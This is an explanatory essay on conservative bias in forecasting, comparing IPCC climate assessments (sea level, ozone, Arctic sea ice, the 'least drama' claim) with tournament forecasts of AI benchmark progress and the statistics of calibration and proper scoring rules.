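# Conservative bias in climate assessments and in forecasts of AI benchmark progress

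## What does it mean to call a forecast conservative?

Conservative bias in forecasting is a tendency to predict less change, or less harm, than later occurs. Critics have found it in predictions about both climate and AI. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists lean towards less alarming predictions, or "err on the side of least drama". Arctic summer sea ice, which shrank faster than climate models had projected, became a standard example. Entrants in a 2021 forecasting contest predicted far lower scores on a test of competition mathematics than AI systems reached within a year.

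Whether climate assessments and AI benchmark forecasts make the same kind of error depends on what "conservative" means, and people use the word in several senses. It also depends on what kind of statement they are judging, because climate scientists and AI forecasters make different kinds.

### Assessments, projections and forecasts

An assessment is a report in which appointed experts review the published literature and agree on findings. The best-known climate assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body with 195 member countries that two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) explains that hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The authors use standard phrases to show how certain they are of each finding. In the 2007 report, they called it "likely"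 that intense tropical cyclone activity had increased in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" that humans had contributed.

The IPCC does not do its own research, run models or take measurements, as it states in a companion fact sheet on the literature it uses (IPCC, 2024). An assessment can therefore be more cautious than the studies it reviews, but hardly less cautious.

Most of the numbers about the future in these reports are projections, which state what will happen if emissions follow a given path. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, all things considered. The IPCC glossary similarly defines a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario, whose social and economic assumptions "may or may not be realized", and a climate prediction or forecast as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do. A projection becomes a forecast once someone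 calls it "most likely", according to the definition that IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, takes from IPCC data guidelines.

The difference between a projection and a forecast matters when someone checks an old number against what happened. Suppose a model projects two degrees of warming if emissions stay low, but emissions rise steeply and the world warms by three. The projection has not failed, because it applied only to low emissions. A forecast of two degrees would have failed, because the forecaster had to predict emissions too. Brysse and colleagues often write of IPCC "predictions" where the IPCC would say projections. This does little harm unless emissions moved well away from the scenario.

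Climate projections usually come with a range, but that range is often just the spread between different models, which is not necessarily a probability distribution. The IPCC glossary notes that sets of model runs leave systematic model errors unaddressed. If every model lacks the same process, their results can agree closely and all be wrong.

### Benchmarks and forecasting tournaments

The AI predictions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually as a percentage. MATH consists of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level. Other benchmarks consist of practical tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes SWE-bench Verified, in which systems resolve real issues in Python software, and OSWorld,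 in which they carry out simple tasks on a computer.

A question about a benchmark needs a date and a rule for settling it. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose group released MATH and who commissioned the 2021 contest, gives his rule in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The answer is the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any system as of 30 June of the year in question, and systems may not train on the test questions. The highest accuracy so far can rise but cannot drop, so if a forecast that it will stay the same is wrong, it is too low.

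In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score them once the results are in. Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform on which professional forecasters earn money for accuracy, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. As he describes in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters had to give a whole probability distribution over the possible scores, not just a best guess. Each distribution gives a median (the score that the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) and every other percentile. The platform then combines the individual distributions into a crowd forecast.

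To pay for such curves, the organisers need a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a number, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines one as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and reports a probability *r*. A naive rule would pay her *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. Her expected pay would be 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*, so she would do best by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic rule instead gives her the logarithm of the probability she assigned to whatever happened. Her expected score is then 0.7 ln *r* + 0.3 ln(1 − *r*), which peaks at *r* = 0.7 with a value of about −0.61. Reporting 0.9 would lower it to −0.76, and reporting 0.5 would lower it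 to −0.69. A proper rule thus removes the incentive to shade a forecast in either direction, but it doesn't correct a forecaster who is honest and mistaken. The scientists who write climate assessments are not paid under any such rule.

### Three things "conservative" can mean

A forecaster might give a median of 40 for next year's score on a benchmark and a one-in-ten chance that the score will exceed 60.

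Her central estimate may be too low. Perhaps her evidence supported a median of 50. If she makes this mistake regularly, well over half of the outcomes she forecasts will be above her medians, most of them by unremarkable amounts.

Or the median of 40 may be sound while the upper tail is too thin. The evidence might have justified a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 75, when the forecaster gave that chance to exceeding 60. Her forecasts will look fine to anyone who checks only the medians, but she will occasionally be badly surprised. (Statisticians often call an interval "conservative" when it is wider than necessary, which is nearly the opposite fault.) The cause can be as simple as a limit in the forecasting software. Hypermind's interface capped the width of some distributions, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in his notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???"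 He later gave a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the actual result inside his 90% interval.

Climate science has also neglected a tail risk. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a familiar central estimate is three degrees. Brysse and colleagues point to an experiment in which a large number of simplified model runs gave a nearly 5% probability to a sensitivity above eight degrees. They say the IPCC's 2007 report did not explore the implications much.

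In the last sense, a forecast is conservative when its authors leave out a dramatic possibility or mention it only in mild terms. The 2007 report gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea level rise by 2100. Its authors could calculate reasonably well how much warming seawater would expand and how much mountain glaciers and the surface of the ice sheets would melt. They could not calculate how fast the ice sheets might begin to slide into the sea, so they added a small allowance, assuming that ice flow would stay about the same, and said so in caveats. They reported "no consensus" on the long-term future of Antarctica.

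Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to give an estimate might be the ultimate form of under-prediction, which seems too strong. Several of the 2007 authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information available, and admitting a gap is not the same as giving a low number. But a reader who remembers only "0.59 metres" still comes away with a low number. An omission is also the hardest of these faults to check afterwards, because there is no stated probability to compare with the outcome.

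### Little change and less alarm

Calling a forecast too low can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The forecaster may lean towards little change, expecting next year to look much like this one, or towards less alarm, preferring whichever outcome sounds less frightening. Brysse and colleagues define caution in terms of alarm, as "erring on the side of less rather than more alarming predictions". But they explain the tendency by saying that scientists demand more evidence for conclusions that are "surprising, dramatic, or alarming", and "surprising" refers to change rather than alarm.

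When ice is melting, a forecast that most of it will remain is conservative in both senses, because it predicts little change and is also reassuring. Evidence about ice therefore cannot show whether forecasters lean toward predicting little change or toward reassurance.

A forecast can be conservative in expecting little change without being reassuring, as forecasts of clean technology costs show. If low-carbon energy stays near today's cost, it will be more expensive to stop burning fossil fuels than if the cost falls quickly, so expecting little change is the gloomier outlook. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked earlier forecasts of energy technology costs, some from experts and some from statistical models, against the values observed in 2019. The models did better, but every method underestimated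 progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies, along with social and market forces, changed the structure of the whole energy sector. Whatever the reason, the forecasts erred towards the gloomier outlook, and a wish to avoid alarm would have pushed them the other way. This shows that forecasts can underestimate change even when doing so reassures no one. It doesn't refute the least-drama claim, which is about climate scientists and not about people who estimate technology costs.

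AI benchmarks are an intermediate case. A low forecast is clearly a forecast of little change, but whether it is also less alarming than a high one depends on the person. A large jump in scores will frighten someone who worries about losing control of AI, but may delight someone who hopes for new medicines.

### Telling a bias from a miss

Judging whether forecasters are biased, rather than whether a single forecast was too low, requires a common scale for misses. If the result is 65 for the earlier forecaster, whose median was 40 and whose 90th percentile was 60, she missed by 25 points. That number means little by itself, because the same miss would be unremarkable for someone who had said she was very uncertain. The outcome percentile accounts for this by measuring where the result falls in the forecaster's own distribution. Here it is above the 90th. If her distribution is bell-shaped,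 it is about the 95th, which means she gave only about a 5% chance to anything higher.

In Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, the result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile and the result on MMLU at the 66th, so neither was surprising.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) states that events with a declared probability *p* should "occur with relative frequency *p*". A forecaster gives a 10% probability to results above her own 90th percentile, so if she is calibrated, a tenth of her results will land there over many forecasts. Another tenth will land between her 80th and 90th percentiles, and so on down to zero, so the outcome percentiles will be spread evenly over the whole scale.

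Let *F*(*x*) be the probability the forecaster gives to a result of *x* or less, so that the outcome percentile is 100 times *F*(*X*), where *X* is the actual result. If *X* follows her distribution, and the distribution has no jumps or gaps, the chance that *F*(*X*) is at most *p* equals the chance that *X* is at most *F*⁻¹(*p*). That chance is *F*(*F*⁻¹(*p*)), which equals *p*, so *F*(*X*) is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

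*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the shapes that appear when percentiles are not evenly spread. When distributions are too narrow, the percentiles often pile up at both ends in a U, because too many results fall above or below the range the forecasts treated as likely. When distributions are too wide, the percentiles bunch in the middle. Bias, a tendency to miss in one direction over many forecasts, produces a slope, with few percentiles at one end and many at the other. If the forecasts run low, the percentiles cluster near 100. The U and the slope are easy to confuse if one looks only at the results that came out high, because a forecaster who is overconfident but unbiased has many of those too. Only her misses on the low side show that she isn't biased.

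Percentiles can be evenly spread even when every forecast is flawed. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are too low by the same amount, and the third's are centered correctly but cover too wide a range. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the percentiles look almost perfectly even because the errors cancel.

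Something similar happened with real questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions from Metaculus, a site that pools the forecasts of a large crowd. The outcome percentiles gave no evidence of bias when taken together, but when split by subject they showed that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. So the choice of which forecasts to pool can hide a bias, and presumably can also make one appear.

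A perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result at or above her 95th percentile about once in twenty forecasts. A lecturer at CUSO, a group of Swiss universities, says, "We can't assess calibration with one forecast/observation pair". But one miss still gives some evidence of bias. Suppose a biased forecaster gets results above her 95th percentile 20% of the time and a calibrated one 5% of the time. One such result then multiplies the odds that she is biased by four. If those odds began at one to four, they are now even, which is a reason to look at her other forecasts but not enough to conclude that she is biased. A result at the 99.9th percentile is much stronger evidence, but mainly about that one distribution. It is good evidence that the curve was too low or too thin, but weak evidence about which way the next one will miss.

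This calculation assumes that nobody chose the forecast because it missed. But people will talk about the misses, and even among twenty independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts, there is a 64% chance that at least one result lands above its forecast's 95th percentile.

It also assumes that the misses are independent, which is often the weaker assumption. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a news item from an Italian climate research centre, reports the energy study's caveat that it covered one period and "correlated energy technologies". A wave of new policy can make a dozen cost forecasts wrong at once. Similarly, if one new language model sets the record on both MATH and MMLU, two benchmark forecasts fail because of a single surprise.

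## What is the claim that climate assessments "err on the side of least drama"?

The least-drama claim rests on a few published comparisons between climate projections and outcomes, several of which share data. Brysse and colleagues brought them together to respond to sceptics, who for two decades had accused climate scientists of exaggerating the danger to win media attention and research money. Sceptics often quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped that scientists would be both.

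By 2013, climate scientists had been publishing specific projections for more than twenty years, long enough to check some of them. Brysse and colleagues reviewed existing checks by others, found that the projections had mostly been about right or too low, and proposed a reason. They also included two case studies, drawing on interviews they held between 2008 and 2011 with ozone researchers and with scientists who study the West Antarctic Ice Sheet.

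### The comparisons behind the claim

The most influential of these checks, the one-page *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007), compared measurements with the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report, which start in 1990. Carbon dioxide had followed the projected path almost exactly. The world had warmed by 0.33°C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm a year.

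That is a big gap, but the IPCC had not ruled out a rise this large. The measurements followed the upper limit of its range, which allowed for uncertainty about ice on land. Rahmstorf and colleagues also warned that the period was short and that natural swings within the climate system could explain much of the difference. They attributed most of the rapid rise to the expansion of warming seawater and to melting glaciers outside the polar regions, and said the ice sheets had contributed little so far.

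The temperature result did not hold when the Potsdam Institute added data up to 2010. In its *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, the warming trend was 0.17 or 0.19°C per decade, depending on the data set, compared with projections of 0.15 to 0.20°C. A few cooler years had brought the trend back to the middle of the projected range. Sea level was still rising at 3.3 mm a year, compared with a best estimate of 1.9 mm.

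Roger Pielke Jr. published a longer comparison in 2008 that went back to the first IPCC report, from 1990. He summarized it in a comment under *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008), a critical post by Stefan Rahmstorf on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. He wrote that temperatures had come out at the low end of the 1990 range and the high end of the 2001 range, and that the best estimate for sea level had been too high in 1990 and too low in 2001.

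Brysse and colleagues report that the 1990 projections were too high. But in their summary they describe a tendency towards no bias or underestimation "in the most recent three assessments", which excludes the 1990 report. This omission matters a good deal because there were only four reports.

One reason to leave out the 1990 projection is that, as Rahmstorf pointed out, its scenario covered only greenhouse gases and ignored aerosols, the airborne particles that on balance cool the planet. The real climate responded to both, so measurements cannot directly test the projection. Rahmstorf also complained that Pielke had drawn each projection as a single line, without its uncertainty range, so nobody could tell whether it had failed. Both points seem fair, but the second applies equally to Brysse and colleagues, who relay the sea-level result as "3.3 against less than 2".

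The choice of end year also affects the comparison. Pielke's *Global temperature trends and IPCC* found that by 2013 warming was running below the projections of all four reports.

The third item in the review is the National Academies' *Restructuring Federal Climate Research* (2009), in which a committee of the US National Research Council wrote that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative". The committee was setting priorities for federal research and discussed old projections briefly in its introduction. For temperature and sea level, it only cited Rahmstorf and colleagues. Its other main example was Chinese carbon dioxide emissions, which projections had assumed were growing by 3 to 4% a year and which a later inventory put at 10 to 11%. That mistake was about economic growth and energy use, so it is weak evidence of how climate scientists judge the climate. The committee took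 the errors as a sign of how uncertain projections are, and did not suggest that scientists lean one way.

*The Copenhagen Diagnosis* (2009), written by 26 researchers, reviewed work that had appeared since the drafting of the IPCC's 2007 report. According to Brysse and colleagues, it found that warming had matched the models at 0.19°C per decade, but several other changes had exceeded expectations. Sea level was rising at 3.4 mm a year, about 80% above past projections. Rain had grown heavier in places that were already wet, the ice sheets were melting faster, and summer sea ice in the Arctic had fallen well below the worst case in the models.

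Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that these data "overlap substantially" with those of the 2007 comparison, but still call the report an independent analysis by a different group. But Stefan Rahmstorf and Richard Somerville, two of the seven people who wrote the 2007 paper, are also on the report's author list in the Potsdam Institute's *Climate Scientists make 'Copenhagen Diagnosis'*. The shared data matter more than the shared authors. If a natural upswing had inflated the sea-level trend between 1993 and 2006, it would have affected all four reviews, so for sea level they amount to something close to a single observation.

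The remaining evidence in the review doesn't compare projections with outcomes. Frozen ground holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and no IPCC projection had yet counted the gases it would release as it thawed. That omission lowers the projections, though Brysse and colleagues don't estimate by how much. They also compare the IPCC's view of hurricanes with that of a later panel of ten experts, and here the IPCC was, if anything, bolder. Its 2007 report called it "likely" that intense storm activity would go on increasing, while the panel thought a substantial rise in the most intense storms only "more likely than not".

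Brysse and colleagues admit that they covered only a small part of climate projections, and that each case may have had several causes.

### From a pattern to a cause

If IPCC projections do come out low more often than high, something must make scientists more wary of over-predicting than of under-predicting. Brysse and colleagues attribute this to the values of science. They argue that researchers admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they hold dramatic results, which stir emotion, to a higher standard of proof. A general fear of being wrong can't explain the pattern, they say, because it would make scientists just as wary of predicting too little as too much. Nor can a habit of staying close to what colleagues think, because errors would then fall on both sides. Political attacks push in the same direction, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that these are the main cause, because the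 IPCC recruits from all over the world and the attacks have been fiercest in the United States.

The argument is weakest where it claims that staying close to accepted views produces both overestimates and underestimates. That holds if the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the accepted figure. When the climate keeps changing in one direction, scientists who stay close to earlier figures will usually underestimate the change. This is close to the paper's own concession that predictions may "lag systematically behind" a system under constant pressure to change. Such a lag would produce low projections even if scientists had no dislike of drama.

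Brysse and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that the values of science can lead scientists to avoid dramatic conclusions even without political influence. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused the extinction. Geologists had long explained the past through slow, familiar processes, and sudden catastrophes reminded them of biblical floods. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues would favour whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

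This example is better evidence that scientists lean towards little change than that they lean away from alarm. It shows them preferring the familiar, but nobody alive had anything to fear from the answer. It is also a single dispute, chosen with the knowledge that the dramatic side had turned out to be right. Testing whether scientists are too hard on dramatic ideas would also require counting the ones they correctly rejected.

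Their other support comes from statistics. Researchers commonly accept an effect as real only if their data pass a 95% or even 99% confidence test. This convention reduces false alarms (Type 1 errors) but causes researchers to miss some real effects (Type 2 errors). The test concerns whether an effect exists, while a projection estimates how big a change will be, but the test can still affect the projection. If scientists leave an effect out of a total until they have firm evidence for it, they are in practice counting it as zero, and the total will be too low if the effect would have raised it.

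### NASA's ozone warning of 1992

In January 1992 NASA's second Airborne Arctic Stratospheric Experiment found greatly raised levels of chlorine monoxide, which takes part in the reactions that destroy ozone, high above the Arctic. These reactions need sunlight, which returns to the Arctic in spring, and some key steps take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. If the air stayed cold until the sun came back, the ozone loss could be severe. On 3 February NASA warned in a press release that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could open that spring.

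The late winter was warmer than expected. The cloud particles did not form, the Arctic lost less ozone than the scientists had feared, and no hole appeared.

A *Washington Times* editorial in May called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic" and accused people at NASA of wanting to create a panic. The *Wall Street Journal* reported another blow to NASA's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, implied that the work had been "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole did form in the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, and it was comparable to the Antarctic ozone holes of some years.

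This case is odd evidence for the least-drama claim, because NASA's scientists had erred towards drama. Brysse and colleagues use it to show what happens to people who do. It establishes that a false alarm can harm the people who raise it, and that at least one agency resolved to be more careful afterwards. The argument also requires evidence that later forecasts were too low as a result, which this case doesn't provide.

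The scientists used the chemistry to project what would happen if the cold lasted. Newspapers treated this projection as a forecast of what would happen, and when the weather changed they called it a false alarm. NASA might have avoided much of the trouble, without making the warning any less dramatic, if it had stated the condition more plainly and given a probability that the cold would last.

Two of the interviews bear more directly on the claim. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios the scientists' own best guesses had been worse than the figures they published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. The least-drama claim predicts such a gap between what scientists believe and what they publish. But these are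 two people's impressions, and both men are known for ozone research. A proper test would collect authors' private estimates before drafting begins and compare them with the published ones.

### Ice sheets in the 2007 report

If the West Antarctic Ice Sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by three to six metres over centuries to millennia. In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might shrink after that. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, new observations showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a passing fluctuation, but many others began to doubt the models.

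Brysse and colleagues describe four ways the 2007 authors could have handled the problem. They could have used the ice-sheet models anyway and explained their flaws in caveats. They could have made rough estimates by several simpler methods, published them all, and discussed how far to trust each. They could have published a figure that left out any speeding-up of the ice and labelled it a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to publish a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres that assumed ice flow would stay about the same, and to address possible changes in flow only in caveats.

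The simpler methods would have given much higher numbers. Rahmstorf had fitted a line relating past sea-level rise to past warming and used it to project 0.5 to 1.4 metres above the 1990 level by 2100 (RealClimate, 2008). Other estimates published soon after the IPCC report went as high as two metres. The IPCC's 2007 authors knew of some of this work but left it out, partly because it had not yet been peer reviewed.

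Brysse and colleagues call the chosen option "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives". It was less alarming than the rough estimates and the lower bound, but it is doubtful that it was less alarming than using the models. They had been simulating slower changes in the ice than observers were now seeing, and could well have produced a figure just as low.

The summary acknowledged the gap. As quoted by RealClimate (2007), it said that if the contribution from ice flow grew in step with warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, taking the highest figure from 0.59 to as much as 0.79 metres. It added that larger values "cannot be excluded". Michael Oppenheimer nevertheless complained in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg was using the published range to argue that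 sea-level rise was no big deal.

The least-drama paper (Brysse and colleagues, 2013) continues an argument in which one of its four authors, Oppenheimer, had already taken a side. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's search for agreement focused policymakers on the expected outcome and could hide more extreme ones. Five scientists who had worked on the report, Solomon, Alley and colleagues, rejected the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), objecting to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. Three of the five (Susan Solomon, Richard Alley and Jonathan Gregory) are also the people Brysse and colleagues cite as defending the decision in interviews.

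*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), a separate study, uses interviews and IPCC documents to examine how the decision came about. New data were the main reason the old agreement collapsed, as the IPCC authors themselves said, but the organisation of the work made things worse. The report had a new chapter structure and new writing teams, which treated similar problems differently. Extracts in a post by the climatologist Judith Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, give two examples. For climate sensitivity, the IPCC authors printed the whole spread of conflicting results with their probabilities. For the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level, the working group on the effects of climate change gave a range and said how confident it was, while the group responsible for the physical science chose not to.

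These comparisons show that the IPCC's rules did not require leaving the number out. They are also evidence against a general aversion to drama, since very high climate sensitivity is as dramatic as anything in the report, and the report still gave a wide range for it.

Another difficulty for the claim is that nobody interviewed mentioned any pressure to reach a consensus. O'Reilly and colleagues allow that the assessors may have been right not to force one where none existed, though the assessors could have published the range of competing numbers and acknowledged their disagreement. *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by the least-drama paper's four authors and three colleagues, extends the inquiry to assessments of acid rain and ozone and describes a felt need among assessors to speak with one voice. Assessors could act on such a need without noticing it as pressure, which would reconcile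 the book with the interviews but also makes the idea harder to test.

Curry saw a different kind of failure in the same history. She thought the 2001 authors had made the first mistake by being overconfident and giving too narrow a range, and that the 2007 authors should have said plainly that they now knew less than their predecessors had thought.

### Restraint, or a preference for what can be calculated

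The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt made the fullest criticism of the least-drama claim in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (RealClimate, 2019). He accepts that the IPCC has made missteps, but calls the examples "weak tea" as evidence of a bias against drama. He thinks the ice-sheet decision shows that scientists favour what they can quantify over what they can only describe, and that the ozone episode shows they should state their conditions more clearly.

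Schmidt also gives examples of scientists who made dramatic predictions. Some predicted in the 2010s that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, based on little more than an extrapolated curve. Others predicted imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt criticized the sea-ice predictions, and he says they bothered him because they lacked a physical basis. He had also joined in a dramatic prediction of Arctic ozone loss in 2005, which proved skilful.

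Examples of individual scientists making bold predictions are weak evidence against the claim, because it describes a tendency, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that this tendency is stronger in groups writing assessments than in scientists working alone. Rahmstorf made a similar point in a comment below the essay. He thought the scientists who made dramatic predictions were exceptions, and that a text that many authors must approve tends towards the lowest common denominator. Another commenter, Urs Neu, agreed with Schmidt that scientists stick to what they can calculate, but observed that this can also mislead people about the worst case.

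Neu's remark suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If scientists leave out whatever they can't calculate, the direction of the error will depend on what is missing. Projections will tend to be low if they omit faster ice flow or thawing permafrost, and high if they omit something that cools the planet. If scientists shy away from drama, projections should be low in both cases. The 1990 report left out the cooling effect of aerosols, and its temperature projections ran high. That favours Schmidt's explanation, at least if the report omitted aerosols because scientists could not yet quantify them. This is only one case, the one that Brysse and colleagues set aside when they summed up.

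Schmidt's explanation accounts less well for the decision not to present 0.59 metres as a lower bound. The authors considered labelling the figure as probably too low, which would have required a different heading on the same table but no new calculation. They may have decided against it because they thought it would overstate what they knew, since they also wrote that the flow of ice "could increase or decrease in the future". They may also have thought it sounded too alarming. It is unclear from the published accounts of their reasoning which explanation is right.

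Brysse and colleagues are more tentative about the least-drama idea than many who cite them. They present it as one plausible cause among several and say they do not mean it as a criticism of scientists. They concede that the 2007 authors may have made the best judgment they could on the sea-level range, and that "only time will tell" whether the range, which runs to the end of the century, was too low.

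## Did Arctic sea ice melt faster than projected, and does it still?

Arctic sea ice melts back every summer and reaches its smallest extent in September. Until about 2012, September ice shrank much faster than most climate models had simulated. Since 2005 it has shrunk so slowly that most simulations of those years show more loss than occurred. Winter ice had also held steady but fell to record lows in 2025 and 2026.

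Scientists usually measure the ice by its extent, which is the total area of all map cells with at least 15% ice cover.

### The comparison of 2007

Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007), in *Arctic sea ice decline*, compared the observed ice with the models the IPCC used for its 2007 report. Satellites have measured the ice continuously since late 1978, and for earlier years, back to 1953, the team used a patchier record from early satellites, aircraft and ships. Of the 18 models they examined, they kept the 13 whose average September extent between 1953 and 1995 was within 20% of the observed average.

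The modellers used estimates of the real greenhouse gas concentrations for the twentieth century and a scenario only for the last few years. The comparison is therefore mostly a hindcast, a simulation of years that have already passed, and wrong guesses about emissions can explain very little of any mismatch.

Between 1953 and 2006, September Arctic sea ice shrank by 7.8% a decade, while the average decline across the models was 2.5%. Modelling groups ran several models more than once from slightly different starting conditions, but no run matched the observed trend, and the fastest lost 5.4% a decade. From 1979 to 2006, when measurements are more reliable, the ice shrank by 9.1% a decade, compared with a model average of 4.3%. Five of 29 runs came close to the observed rate for this period, all of them from two models. By 2006, summer ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the model average.

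In a 2007 conference abstract, *Arctic Sea Ice Decline*, Stroeve, Holland and colleagues gave the same four trends and added that the Arctic Ocean could be free of summer ice by 2060 if the observed trend continued. Model projections of that date ranged from 2050 to well beyond 2100.

Some of the decline may have come from internal variability, the ups and downs that the climate produces by itself, rather than from greenhouse gases. To separate the two, Stroeve and colleagues averaged many model runs. The ups and downs come at different times in different runs, so averaging cancels most of them and leaves the forced change, the part that outside drivers cause. They then estimated the forced share of the decline in two ways. For 1979 to 2006, dividing the multi-model trend by the observed trend (4.26 by 9.12) gave 47%. Subtracting the multi-model mean's changes from the observed extent, year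 by year, and measuring the remaining trend gave 57%. For the longer period, the two methods gave 33% and 38%.

These percentages assume that the multi-model mean shows the true response to greenhouse gases, which the mismatch had put in doubt. If the models respond too weakly, the forced share must be higher. The estimate therefore shows how large a part chance must have played if the models were sound, but it can't be used to decide whether the gap came from chance or from faulty models.

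Stroeve and colleagues found some evidence for each explanation. Between 1989 and 1995, a pattern of winter winds called the Northern Annular Mode was stronger than at any time in the previous hundred years. It carried much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice that remained melted more easily. If those winds were a natural fluctuation, the ice would have shrunk more slowly without them. But most of the models represented ice thickness crudely, and the two that best matched observations from the satellite years were among those that represented it in more detail.

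### Two more generations of models

Modelling centres run their models under common rules in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The 2007 study used models from the third phase, CMIP3. *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with 56 runs from 20 newer models. Observed September ice extent shrank by 840,000 square kilometres a decade between 1979 and 2011. The newer models simulated an average decline of 500,000 square kilometres a decade, and the older ones 350,000. Stroeve and colleagues again divided the simulated decline by the observed one, and with the newer models they put the forced share of the decline at 60%.

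Six of the 56 individual runs lost ice faster than the real Arctic, and one run came close to losing all its September ice as early as 2016. Nine runs had no statistically significant decline over the 33 years.

The 2012 paper also reduced the older mismatch by correcting the observations. The records from before and after 1979 did not join smoothly. When Stroeve and colleagues adjusted them to agree over the years they shared, the early extents came down, and the observed trend for 1953 to 2011 fell from 670,000 to 440,000 square kilometres a decade. The CMIP3 mean for that period was 220,000. On the corrected record, then, the old models were too slow by a factor of two, where the uncorrected record had made it three. (The paper describes the CMIP5 trend of 270,000 as less than a third of the observed one, but by its own figures it is about 60%.)

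It is less clear why the newer models did better. Some had improved physics, such as a way to represent the meltwater ponds that darken the ice in summer. But Stroeve and colleagues thought modellers might also have put more work into tuning, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until a simulation resembles the observations. If a model was tuned to a decline that had already been observed, its match with that decline is little evidence of its accuracy.

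Rosenblum and Eisenman argue for another explanation, volcanic eruptions, in *Faster Arctic sea ice retreat in CMIP5 than in CMIP3* (2016). A large eruption cools the planet for a few years. Two occurred early in the satellite record, in 1982 and 1991, so a simulation that includes them starts cooler and therefore warms more steeply afterwards. Some of the older models did not include eruptions.

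*Sea Ice Trends in Climate Models* (Rosenblum and Eisenman, 2017) examined 118 CMIP5 runs of the years 1979 to 2013, using ice averaged over the whole year. In 13 of them, or 11%, Arctic ice retreated at least as fast as observed. But every run with a realistic ice trend had warmed the globe about 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as the real world, and the runs with realistic warming all underestimated the ice loss by at least 30%.

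In a given model, ice extent falls roughly in proportion to global warming, so Rosenblum and Eisenman could estimate what each run would have done with the right amount of warming:

adjusted ice trend = simulated ice trend × (observed warming ÷ simulated warming)

A run that loses ice at exactly the observed rate but warms 1.4 times too fast drops to 71% of the observed rate after the adjustment. None of the 118 adjusted runs still matched the observed ice loss. As a check, the researchers searched simulations of 1900 to 2100 for 35-year periods with about the observed amount of warming. They found 1,232, many overlapping, and the ice retreated as fast as observed in only one.

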